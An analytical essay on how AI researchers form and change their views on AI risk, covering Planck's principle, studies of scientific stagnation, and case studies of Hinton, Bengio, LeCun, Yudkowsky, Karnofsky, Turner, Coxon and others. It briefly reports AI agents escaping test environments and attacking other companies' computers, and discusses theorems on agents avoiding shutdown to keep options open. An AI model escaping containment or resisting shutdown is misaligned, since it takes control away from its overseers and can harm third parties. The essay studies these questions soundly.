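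But other explanations would produce the same 91%. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, employees hear one another's forecasts every day, and many have a financial interest in the company's success. The agreement between staff and the public about AI's present abilities helps a little in choosing among these explanations, because staff who simply had an inflated opinion of their product should have rated today's AI more highly than the public did. The agreement also means that anything staff know that others don't must mostly concern the speed of improvement or unreleased models.

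Researchers could narrow down the reasons for the staff's view by putting the same questions to engineers at a bank or an airline who use as many AI agents but own no shares in an AI company and don't socialize with people who build AI. If about 90% of them also expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, using the tools would be enough to explain the staff's view. If the figure was closer to 40%, either the staff have seen something in unreleased models, or their view depends more on who joined and whom they talk to. Anthropic could help separate these explanations by asking new employees the same questions on their first day, before they have seen the models or met their colleagues, and again a year later.

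## Whether established scientists resist new ideas

Scientists have long hoped that newcomers would judge an idea more fairly than people who have spent decades working with rival ideas. Darwin wrote in *On the Origin of Species* that he did not expect to convince experienced naturalists, but looked to "young and rising naturalists" who could see both sides. Clerestory's *Walking the Planck* (2020) quotes him alongside a bleaker remark by the physicist Max Planck, usually shortened to "science advances one funeral at a time". Planck thought that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it.

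If Planck was right, long immersion makes people worse at recognising a new truth. But his remark combines three claims that need different evidence:

- Older scientists accept new theories later than younger ones, if at all.
- Leading scientists keep rival approaches out of their field.
- Fields change mainly because newcomers join them, and much less because existing members change their minds.

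A scientist can reject a theory without blocking its publication. According to *Planck, Photon Statistics, and Bose-Einstein Condensation* (2007), Planck had the main say in what was published in the leading physics journal of the time, *Annalen der Physik*. He strongly disagreed with Einstein's paper on photons, the particles of light, but let him publish it. A scientist may also be willing to hear rival ideas but be so eminent that nobody brings her any.

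### Age and the acceptance of new theories

In 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested whether older scientists are slower to accept new ideas by studying when British scientists accepted evolution after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Most had accepted it by 1869, and among them, older scientists had done so about as quickly as younger ones. The few who still had not accepted it were, on average, almost ten years older than those who had. Overall, age explained less than a tenth of the variation in acceptance.

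In geology, older scientists were at first more likely to accept that continents move, an idea most of their colleagues still rejected in the early 1960s. Peter Messeri traced when 96 North American earth scientists adopted it as a working assumption. Those who had done so by 1963 were, on average, nineteen years further into their careers than those who had not. After strong evidence arrived in 1966 and 1967, the gap narrowed and then reversed. Messeri argues that supporting an unpopular theory can damage a career, and that senior scientists can better withstand the damage. Once the theory is respectable, younger scientists tend to adopt it faster.

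If Messeri is right, the first prominent academics to take AI risk seriously, when most of their colleagues still dismissed it, should have included eminent people with little to lose. Hinton and Bengio fit that description. But two people are too few to test this, and in AI Impacts' survey, seniority made little difference to how dangerous researchers thought AI was.

The geologists also changed their minds too quickly for the deaths of older scientists to explain the shift. By the early 1970s the great majority accepted that continents move. Many had good reasons for their earlier doubts. When Alfred Wegener argued for continental drift decades before, he had noticed how well the continents fit together but had no workable account of what moved them. A geologist who rejected his theory in the 1920s and accepted its successor in 1970 may have judged the evidence well both times.

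Planck's own career is a weak example of his principle. His early work on heat, whose reception prompted the remark, seems to have won general acceptance in little more than ten years. Wilhelm Ostwald, one of his leading opponents, was only five years older than Planck, while Ludwig Boltzmann, who helped persuade other scientists, was fourteen years older. Quantum theory took eleven years to gain acceptance, according to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, whom Clerestory also quotes. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Science advances one funeral at a time* says that many scientists also changed their views during their lifetimes about whether genes can jump between chromosomes and whether bacteria cause stomach ulcers.

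Some scientists never accept a new theory. The chemist Joseph Priestley rejected the theory of oxygen all his life, and Copernicus made few converts for almost a century after his death. The philosopher Brad Wray, quoted in Hektoen International, calls Planck's principle "a myth". He is roughly right about the claim that older scientists resist new ideas more, but studies of age don't test whether leading scientists keep rivals out. Historians also mostly study theories that won, so they would miss any true theory that established scientists had permanently suppressed.

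### What happened after 452 deaths

The best evidence on whether leading scientists keep rivals out comes from Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* From a list of 12,935 elite American life scientists, they identified the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Half of the 452 were 61 or younger when they died.

The economists took each paper that a star's laboratory had published in the last five years of the star's life and used software from the National Library of Medicine to find other papers on the same topic. They treated each cluster of papers as a subfield, which gave them 3,076 small subfields that had lost a star. They compared these with 31,142 subfields whose stars were still alive, matched on factors such as the star's age and the original paper's citation count. For example, they matched a yeast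 study by Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, with a hepatitis study that appeared in the same journal in the same year. The comparison accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, such as a topic going out of fashion.

After a star scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted, and everyone else published 8.6% more. (*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, NBER's 2016 summary of an early draft, gives the first figure as about 40%.) The 8.6% increase represents more papers than the 20.7% decrease because co-authors had written only about 11% of the total. In a subfield with 100 papers, co-authors' papers would fall from 11 to about 9, and everyone else's would rise from 89 to about 97.

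The extra papers were unusually influential.

| Papers by people who had never worked with the star, ranked by later citations | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| Bottom half | No clear change |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, and hardly any came from the star's established competitors. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions, but drew on more recent research and on ideas from outside the subfield.

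### Deterrence without stubbornness

Azoulay and colleagues measured who published on a topic, not what the stars believed or how they responded to evidence, so their results don't show that the stars clung to outdated beliefs. The researchers who arrived after a star's death also did not generally overturn what the star had taught, which they would have done if the star had been defending a mistaken orthodoxy.

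The stars also had little formal power over rivals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. The economists think outsiders stayed away mainly because they were reluctant to challenge someone so eminent. Outsiders' output rose by about 13% after the death of a star with more citations than the median. It rose by about 4% after the death of a less cited star, but that increase could easily be due to chance.

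Some of the star's power seems to have passed to the star's friends. In the subfields of the more eminent stars, outsiders' output rose by about 14% when few or none of the star's former co-authors sat on grant panels, but did not rise when more of them did. It also rose less in subfields whose members worked closely together or on very similar problems. These comparisons are less certain than the main result, because subfields with well-connected members may differ in other ways and several of the differences could be due to chance.

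Age does not explain the pattern well, because most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young. If scientists held their fields back by growing rigid with age, the deaths of the oldest should have made the most room for newcomers. The oldest may have lost much of their influence before they died, which would fit deterrence better than rigidity.

The study therefore supports the claims about rivals and newcomers, but gives little support to the claim that older scientists can't accept new theories. This matters for judging a veteran, because a field can stagnate around someone who is open to new ideas. The study also doesn't show that the stars did harm overall. The new arrivals published no more in total than before, so they must have been publishing less on other topics. Azoulay and colleagues also suggest that keeping people out may help a very young field by giving it time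 to build on shared assumptions and methods. Pierre Azoulay told MIT News, in *New science blooms after star researchers die, study finds*, that the conclusion was only that stars may "overstay their welcome", not that they are bad.

### Newer studies of age

Several studies have examined whether scientists produce less original work as they get older, a question related to whether they accept other people's new ideas. Packalen and Bhattacharya, in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, searched the text of nearly all biomedical papers since 1946 for recently introduced ideas. Younger researchers were more likely to build on them, and teams with a young first author and an experienced last author were the most likely to. The first author usually does most of the work, and the last author usually runs the laboratory. Experience seems to help people use new ideas if they work with someone younger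 who tries them.

In 2026 Cui and colleagues reported in *Science* that, among 64,385 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, the chance of writing a highly "disruptive" paper fell sharply with career age. To measure a paper's disruption, they counted the later papers that cited it but none of its references, subtracted those that cited both, and divided by the number of later papers that cited the paper or its references. The idea is that scientists stop citing older work once a breakthrough has replaced it.

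Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object that the score tracks citing habits. If only three later papers cite a paper or its references, and two cite the paper alone while one cites both, the score is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33, so an obscure paper counts as disruptive. When they added the missing country names to one of Cui's graphs, Iraq and Nigeria ranked as the most disruptive countries in science. Over 55% of papers from those two countries had positive scores, compared with 27% from China, although scientists in all three countries had been publishing for just over five years on average.

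Cui and colleagues had also attributed a shift towards citing older work to the end of compulsory retirement for American academics in 1994. Larrègue and Gingras reply that the age of references differed clearly between America and Britain in only two years, by about 0.3 of a year, and that references had been getting older for decades in both countries. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) likewise concludes that results based on the index may have little to do with the ability to produce paradigm-shifting research.

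If the index does measure something useful, a long career need not lead to decline. In *The Longevity of Innovation*, Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly scientists enter new fields as they publish more. Each time Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics and computer science, doubled his number of papers, he had covered about 65% more fields. A specialist physicist they used for contrast had covered about 17% more. Scientists who kept moving as Simon did also became less disruptive with age, but late in their careers they still scored about as high as specialists did at the start. However, the study uses the same disputed index, and two of its authors had worked with Cui on the original question. It also can't show that changing fields keeps anyone inventive, since inventive people may get bored sooner and move on.

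On this evidence, someone who has worked only on AI alignment for twenty years is more likely to go stale than someone who has moved between subjects for as long. The same would be true of someone who has worked only on neural networks.

### Who is the old guard in AI?

Pessimists about AI can compare machine learning professors to the opponents Planck described, who are never persuaded of a new idea and eventually die. The professors had the university chairs and the prestigious conferences, while the people who warned of catastrophe wrote on mailing lists and blogs. Some new students now take the danger seriously, and in the pessimists' account the professors who still dismiss it are like Priestley, who defended phlogiston until his death.

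Optimists can say the same of Yudkowsky. He is now a senior figure in the field he helped found, and many younger researchers have turned from his kind of theory to experiments on language models. Some advocates of more radical alignment research make a related charge against the current field. *Science advances one funeral at a time* argues that talented researchers drift towards safe, established topics, and reports that most people its writers polled didn't expect the established approaches to solve the core problems in time. The writers were also inviting people with unconventional ideas to work with them, so they had an interest in finding the field too cautious.

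Both stories rely on the surge in applications to the MATS training programme. The applicants' worry about AI could be used as evidence against the professors, and their preference for experiments as evidence against Yudkowsky. Some of today's established scientists were also once outsiders. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio worked on neural networks when much of the AI establishment thought that approach was a dead end. Azoulay says that today's veterans presumably had to fight an old guard of their own to reach the top.

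Planck also assumed that the new idea was true. A commenter under the LessWrong post recalls that most of the exciting claims he had watched sceptical experts dismiss, such as faster-than-light neutrinos, turned out to be false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 new ideas are right, and that established scientists resist 80% of the right ones and 95% of the wrong ones. They would resist 80 right ideas and 855 wrong ones, so an idea they resist would have about a 9% chance of being right, slightly less than the 10% for new ideas overall. An AI researcher therefore gives no reason to believe her own theory by pointing out that geologists once mocked Wegener.

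It would help more to know who can exclude whom. Machine learning professors decide whom their departments hire and review papers for the main conferences. AI companies, the few large funders of alignment work and the members of the Alignment Forum can also exclude people. Yudkowsky has less of this power than his reputation suggests, since the largest funder's circle tends to be more hopeful than he is. But the star scientists who died had little formal power either, and their eminence seems to have been enough to discourage people from entering their fields.

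Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to keep control more easily where research needs expensive equipment, and fields to change more easily where people work alone or in small groups. By that reasoning, outsiders should find it easier to challenge a conceptual argument about alignment, since that takes little more than time and a place to publish, than a claim about an unreleased model, which only the company's own staff can test.

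Researchers could test whether leading figures in AI deter outsiders from working on their topics by studying what happens when one leaves suddenly. This sometimes happens for reasons unrelated to the topic's prospects, such as illness or a job that stops them publishing. If outsiders then moved in faster than they did on similar topics whose leaders had stayed, the leader's presence had probably been keeping them away. To judge whether the newcomers' work was any better, researchers could check whether they found faults in real models that the previous group had missed. Citations would be a poor measure, because a close community can cite its own mistakes for years.

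## Researchers who changed their minds late

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent people in AI, publicly changed their minds in 2023, after more than thirty years of research. They stopped thinking of machines smarter than people as a distant prospect and began to warn that such machines might soon escape human control. Planck had expected eminent scientists to die unpersuaded. Pessimists often cite Hinton and Bengio because both men clearly understand neural networks. But Yann LeCun, who shared their Turing Award, saw the same advances and still isn't worried.

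### Hinton and digital learning

In May 2023 Hinton left his job as a vice president at Google so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. According to MIT Sloan, he told a conference that week that he had long thought computer models were less powerful than the human brain. He had expected AI to improve as researchers made it more like the brain, and to need another 30 to 50 years or more to overtake people. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views and now thought machines were very close to being more intelligent than people.

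Geoffrey Hinton's change of mind may have been less sudden than it sounds. When CBS News asked him two months earlier about the chances of AI wiping out humanity, he said it was "not inconceivable", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*.

Hinton changed his mind partly because of what language models could do. He has often mentioned PaLM, a Google model from 2022 that could explain why a joke was funny. He was also struck that the largest models of the time could answer questions on far more subjects than any one person, though they had perhaps a trillion connections and a human brain has roughly 100 trillion. He had helped to develop backpropagation, the method that trains these models by working out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusting it. He began to suspect that backpropagation was a better way to learn than whatever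 the brain uses.

His other reason was that digital systems can share what they learn. A company can run thousands of identical copies of a model and train each one on different text. Each copy computes how its connections should change, and the computers average these changes and apply the result to every copy, so every copy learns from all the text. People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so the connection strengths in one brain are of no use in another. They have to put what they know into words.

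Bengio repeats this argument in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023) and adds that speech carries about 39 bits of information per second. At that rate, sending all the connections of a model that has a trillion of them, each stored as a 16-bit number, would take about 13,000 years. A link between computers that carries 100 billion bits per second would do it in under three minutes.

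Engineers had known these facts about hardware for years. The new evidence in 2023 was that systems trained this way could converse and reason well enough for the advantage to matter. The argument also concerns only how fast machines can learn, so someone could accept all of it and expect them to learn very quickly to do what people want. To argue that such machines would be dangerous, Hinton adds that he knows of hardly any case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, apart from babies and their mothers. This analogy is much weaker than the arithmetic about bandwidth.

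Hinton has not claimed to know how things will end. He told an interviewer at the University of Toronto that people might be able to keep smarter machines benevolent, then added, "But maybe not" (U of T News' *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI*). In 2024 he said that his own estimate of the danger was above 50%, but that 10 to 20% was more reasonable after accounting for people who disagreed. In 2025 he sounded somewhat more hopeful, and suggested that developers try to give AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her child.

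In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined more than 400 other scientists in an open letter calling for an international AI regulator and public disclosure of AI security breaches (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). The signatories also want developers to deny internet access by default to models that can hack (Kervin, 2026, *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*).

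### What ChatGPT changed for Bengio

Bengio has written more than Hinton about his earlier views. He began his research career in 1986, and for most of it he gave little thought to misuse or loss of control because machines were so far from human ability. In 2019 he read an early copy of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which warns that people could lose control of machines whose aims differ from theirs. He understood the argument but still believed that AI research was good for the world. Human-level AI seemed to him decades to centuries away, and he expected society to enjoy many benefits before it arrived. He also thought it would probably work quite differently from existing systems, which made it hard to design safeguards for it.

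When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed, because it had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better. His own papers had argued that such systems lacked some ingredients of deliberate reasoning, but GPT-4 seemed to have improved mainly through more computing power, longer training and better data. He had also spent over two years on a method that he thought might supply the missing ingredients. He now estimated, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away. After reading more about AI safety, he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

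The new timeline could account for much of Bengio's alarm by itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he had always thought human-level AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it arrived. If he gave it a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, he would put the chance of a catastrophe in that period at about 1%. Raising the chance of arrival to 90% would raise that estimate to 9%, even though he would have learned nothing about how hard such a system is to control. ChatGPT removed his reason for thinking the problem could wait, but it did not show that Russell's argument was right.

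Bengio also gives psychological reasons for not having acted on the argument sooner. He wrote in 2023 that scientists want to believe their work does good, so they look for reassurance or push aside the thought that it could be destructive. He had understood Russell's case intellectually without taking in what it meant for his own career, and describes himself as "looking the other way". The thought of his grandson, then 20 months old, made this harder to keep up. TIME reports that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust to his new view.

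His later accounts are harsher. In October 2026, he wrote in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* that he had fallen into "motivated reasoning" and had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

Bengio may be right about his own motives, but his 2023 account also includes reasonable grounds for his old opinion. The systems in his laboratory were weak, and many people with no career to protect also thought human-level AI was far off. His 2026 account gives motive much more weight, perhaps because he had thought about it further, or because memories change to fit later beliefs. Someone who changed his mind and attributes his old view to motive can explain the views of every colleague who still holds it in the same way. Bengio warned against something like this in 2023, when he wrote that biases probably still affected his thinking, and that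 people should neither express certainty about doom nor ridicule others' fears as science fiction.

### Hopeful about the method, alarmed about the race

Bengio's views kept changing. In January 2026, he said his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because of his research at LawZero (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). He had founded the non-profit in 2025 to work on what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would have no goals and would not try to please anyone. It would only make predictions about what is true, as honest as possible, and developers could use it to check other AI systems' plans before those systems act. He was now "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals.

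By September, Bengio was telling AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI (BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns*, 2026). That summer, AI agents had escaped their test environments and attacked other companies' computers. He told the UN Security Council the same month that the companies responsible offered "no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). In the October letter, he asked staff who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. He argued that their safety work was not slowing the race enough, and he didn't expect governments to regulate in time.

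Yet Bengio also wrote in the October letter that he felt surer than ever that people would end up with AI they can control. His hope and his fear are consistent if he thinks a safe design exists but companies are racing to build something else. If so, headlines about the two concern different questions. His case for slowing down also doesn't depend on a high estimate of the danger, since he told Wiblin that even a 1% chance of something going very badly wrong was unacceptable to him.

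His hope deserves more caution than his alarm of 2023. Goldman notes that most researchers who fear catastrophe don't share his hope. He leads the project that gives him hope and raises money for it. The letter mentions more than $200 million from Canada and Germany and asks readers to join people like him. He may well be right about Scientist AI, but he now has a stake in one answer, as he did when he was building neural networks.

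### LeCun and the same evidence

LeCun, whose background was much like Bengio's, said in early 2023 that ChatGPT's underlying techniques were not particularly innovative. Bengio had noticed almost the same thing about GPT-4, and it frightened him. If familiar methods plus more computing power could get that far, he no longer knew how much was missing. LeCun instead concluded that a system built from familiar methods would have the known limits of those methods.

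LeCun, like Hinton, also compares machines with people by counting data, but he counts what a child takes in through the eyes. In 2024 he posted a calculation for a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye has about a million nerve fibres, each carrying perhaps ten bytes a second, so the child has taken in around 10¹⁵ bytes. The largest language models were trained on roughly a fiftieth as much, about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text. LeCun concludes that machines that learn mostly from text are missing most of what a child knows about the physical world.

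Both calculations can be correct. Digital copies can share what they learn far faster than people can, and text may still leave out most of what there is to learn. LeCun's figure also gives every byte from the eye equal weight, although a child's view changes little from one moment to the next, and children blind from birth still learn to reason.

LeCun and Bengio don't seem to disagree mainly about dates. LeCun said in 2024 that building the kind of system he favours would take years, if not a decade, which overlaps with Bengio's estimate of 5 to 20 years. But he thinks that engineers will design such systems to pursue the objectives people give them, within limits, and that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. Someone could revise their dates because of GPT-4 without having much reason to change their mind about how advanced AI would behave.

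LeCun hasn't changed his mind about AI risk, but that alone isn't a sign of entrenchment. It would be more worrying if he had predicted that language models could never do certain things, then decided once they did them that those things had never mattered. Some critics accuse him of this. To check, they would need to compare what he predicted, and when, with what happened, and do the same for Hinton and Bengio, who say their own earlier timelines were badly wrong.

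### Yudkowsky and Karnofsky

Yudkowsky reversed his position when he was young. In the late 1990s, as a teenager, he wanted people to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, and in 2000 he co-founded the institute that became MIRI to build one. He reasoned that if there is a real difference between right and wrong, a mind much smarter than ours would discover it and act on it, and if there isn't, nothing would be lost. A few years later he decided that a mind could be extremely intelligent and not care about what people value, in which case his project might have killed everyone.

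He had to abandon the purpose of his own institute to accept this, and nobody was paying him to do so. His change of mind is good evidence that he could follow an argument against his own plans at about 23, but much weaker evidence about the two decades since, when he has had far more to lose by changing his mind again.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, came to the subject as a critic. In 2012 he published a post explaining why he would not recommend donations to MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. One of his objections was that the institute had neglected the difference between tools and agents. Google Maps plans a route better than a person can, but it only displays the route. He thought people could build very powerful AI along the same lines, and this would be much safer than an agent that acts on its own plans.

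By 2016 Karnofsky was leading Open Philanthropy, had made AI risk one of its priorities, and had written publicly about changing his mind. He saw at least a 10% chance that AI would transform the world within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 that year but expressed strong reservations about its research. So Karnofsky had accepted that the problem was serious but not that MIRI was solving it, a distinction that is easy to miss when people describe him as a convert.

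Karnofsky's objection about tools has held up poorly. Companies could have kept to systems that only advise, but they have invested heavily in agents, which Bengio described at Davos as the place to "make the fast buck". Bengio's Scientist AI nevertheless closely resembles the idea of tool AI that led Karnofsky to doubt the danger in 2012, and it is now one of Bengio's main hopes for avoiding that danger.

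### Turner and Garfinkel

Some people have studied the risk arguments closely and come away less convinced. Alex Turner wrote his doctorate on why AI systems might seek power, and in 2021 he and his colleagues published theorems on the subject, which were widely cited in the field. In a simple case, an agent can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and reach any of three others. If its goal ranks the four outcomes at random, its favourite will be one of those three in 75% of cases, so it has a reason to stay on under most goals. If staying on lets it reach 99 outcomes instead of three, the share rises to 99%.

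Turner has since criticised the use of his own theorems as evidence about real systems, though he has not found a mistake in the mathematics. The theorems describe agents that choose perfectly for a given goal, and show for what share of goals it is best to keep options open. Nobody trains a neural network by drawing a goal at random and then computing the best possible behaviour, so that share is weak evidence of what training will produce.

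In 2022 Turner also rejected the common assumption that a system trained by reinforcement learning will come to want reward. He argued that training strengthens whatever processes inside the network led to rewarded behaviour, and that these may have nothing to do with reward. A dog that gets a biscuit for fetching, for example, may come to enjoy fetching. If Turner is right, people have less reason to fear an AI that seizes control of its own reward signal. They could still fear one that learned to want something else its designers didn't intend, as happened with the agent that ignored the coin.

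Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, examined the classic arguments of Bostrom and Yudkowsky in a 2018 talk and a long podcast interview in 2020. He thought the arguments relied too much on a sudden jump from harmless AI to overwhelmingly powerful AI, which would leave no time to notice and fix faults. He also doubted the inference that the goals we build into AI will be disastrous because most possible goals would be. Most ways of putting metal parts together produce something that can't fly, but engineers don't choose among them at random, and they improve a plane's power and steering together.

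Garfinkel still thought AI risk was important enough to keep working on, and he went on to direct the Centre for the Governance of AI. He didn't conclude that AI was safe, but he objected that people were choosing careers based on arguments that few had examined in detail. Yudkowsky expects anyone who studies the problem for long enough to find it harder than it looked, whereas Garfinkel mostly found gaps in the case for doom. Both can happen, because a problem can be hard even if the best-known arguments that it is hard are poor.

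### Two resignations in 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent about three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In his announcement, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In a TIME interview, which The Bhutanese reprinted as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said he left because AI was speeding up and was not under control.

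He was already concerned about the danger when he joined Anthropic. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* relates from the Wall Street Journal that he had moved there earlier that year because of its reputation for safety. He found its efforts sincere, but came to believe that no company could build such powerful AI responsibly without government intervention or an agreement to slow down. His opinion of the remedy had clearly changed. His concern about the danger may have grown too, since he told TIME that it takes time to absorb emotionally that things may go wrong, but he has given no earlier estimate to compare.

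The reactions of Coxon's colleagues support this reading. Evan Hubinger agreed with him in public and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%, yet stayed at Anthropic. Another team leader, Samuel Marks, said that senior employees there are the most concerned (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Coxon and Hubinger seem to differ less about the danger than about whether to leave because of it. Bengio describes a similar disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, who in 1939 discussed a 10% chance that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi thought the cautious course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the worst and prepare.

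David Robinson left OpenAI about a month later, after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He explained why he left in an essay for The Atlantic, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes via TechCrunch. He wrote that OpenAI works by trial and error, which guarantees occasional failures, and that those failures grow as its systems become more capable. He added that he had never met a colleague there who had experience keeping planes in the air or reactors from melting down.

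Robinson criticises how a company works, and in the published extracts he doesn't mention what he once thought about the chance of catastrophe. He wrote safety reports for a living, so he was presumably never indifferent to it. He may have lost faith in OpenAI's method, or doubted it all along and eventually lost patience. He wrote that perhaps he should have stayed and fought for change, but that everyone was too busy sprinting to consider it. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

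If many people follow Bengio's advice and leave, the companies' staff will look calmer even if no one has changed their mind. Suppose 400 of a company's 1,000 researchers are very worried. If half of those 400 leave, the share of worried staff falls from 40% to 25%. Someone reading a later survey might conclude that the people closest to the technology had been reassured.

### How much a reversal should count

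A change of mind is stronger evidence to an outsider when the person has something to lose by it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a scientist who has spent his life on neural networks has a 30% chance of announcing that they are dangerous if they are, and a 10% chance if they aren't. His announcement should triple an outsider's odds that they are dangerous. Someone who runs a charity for reducing AI risk might have a 95% chance of saying the same if they are dangerous and a 90% chance if they aren't, so hearing it from that person should hardly change the outsider's odds.

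| | What the change cost | Main reason given | People around him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | A senior post, late in his career; pride in his life's work | Language models and digital learning | Most academics still dismissed the danger |
| Bengio | Belief that his research did good | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | As for Hinton, who changed at about the same time |
| Yudkowsky | His institute's original purpose | An argument about intelligence and values | Hardly anyone worked on the subject |
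| Karnofsky | A public retreat from his criticism | Powerful AI might come within decades | Close to people who were already worried |
| Turner | The standing of his best-known theorems | An argument about how training works | Some close colleagues shared his doubts |
| Coxon | Anthropic shares | Faster progress and failures of control | Many colleagues shared his fears |

It is often hard to tell how much researchers lose by speaking out. Hinton was 75 and could afford to leave Google. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. The company was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so he may have given up a great deal, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. Robinson had hired a public relations firm, which suggests that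 speaking out can also bring rewards, though it doesn't make his criticism false.

A reversal is also more informative when the person names new evidence, but outsiders then have to avoid counting that evidence twice. ChatGPT is evidence about the speed of AI progress, and anyone can try it. Bengio's alarm at ChatGPT adds only his expert opinion of how much it matters. Someone who updates fully on ChatGPT, then again on Bengio and again on Hinton, has counted much of the same evidence three times. Turner named an argument instead of an event, so readers can work through it themselves and hardly need to know that he changed his mind.

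The influence of friends is the hardest part to judge. Hinton and Bengio moved away from the prevailing opinion among academics, which counts in their favour, but they are old colleagues and Bengio drew on one of Hinton's talks. Karnofsky moved towards the views of people he knew well. In 2017 Open Philanthropy disclosed that he was engaged to Dario Amodei's sister and shared a house with Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy on AI. The disclosure came after he had changed his mind and doesn't show who influenced whom. His friends may simply have had good arguments. But an outsider who already counts Christiano's opinion shouldn't treat Karnofsky's as wholly independent.

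### The people nobody interviews

Another weakness of famous cases is that reporters pick them afterwards. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that people more senior than Coxon had said much the same at least four times since 2023. Coxon's post drew over 115 million views because of its reach and timing, not obviously because of its argument.

In a hypothetical group of 5,000 experienced AI researchers, 2% become much more worried over three years and 2% much less, for reasons unrelated to the facts. That is 100 people in each direction. Newspapers may report ten of the first group and none of the second, because a pioneer who fears his own invention makes a better story than a professor who has become calmer. They also don't interview the other 4,800 about why their views stayed the same.

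Surveys give a rough idea of what other researchers thought. AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers in 2022, before ChatGPT, and again in the autumn of 2023. Between the two surveys, their median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% both times. So the typical researcher shortened their timeline as Hinton and Bengio did, though by less, and became no more worried by this measure. However, the surveys didn't follow the same individuals, and people who choose round numbers may keep answering 5% even as their private doubts grow.

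One way to avoid the problem is to choose a group before knowing who changed their minds. A committee chose Hinton, Bengio and LeCun for the Turing Award years before ChatGPT, for reasons unrelated to AI risk. Suppose a scientist like them would have a 50% chance of becoming alarmed if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it isn't. Hinton's and Bengio's reversals would then each multiply an outsider's odds that the danger is real by 2.5, and LeCun's failure to reverse would multiply them by 0.625.

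| What the outsider counts, starting from 10% | Probability that the danger is real |
|---|---|
| Hinton and Bengio only | 41% |
| Hinton, Bengio and LeCun | 30% |
| All three, treating Hinton and Bengio as one judgment | 15% |

The figures are invented, but leaving out LeCun and counting two old colleagues as independent would turn a small update into a large one. Even this trio is not a perfectly fair sample, because it might have drawn less attention if none of its members had changed his mind.

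### Builders and students of the arguments

Hinton and Bengio spent their careers working on neural networks, and until 2023 neither had spent much time on arguments about AI risk. Decades of building AI did not make them unable to see danger in it, since both changed their minds within months of seeing systems they had not expected. But if Bengio's account is right, his career delayed his change of mind, because he had come across the argument four years earlier and set it aside.

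Hinton and Bengio also misjudged how fast their own field was moving, despite their long experience in it. Hinton had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and Bengio had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. Both came to think they had been badly wrong. This weakens any argument, including LeCun's, that relies on long experience with neural networks to predict what they will do next. It also weakens Hinton's and Bengio's new forecasts, since they come from the same two people whose earlier ones were wrong.

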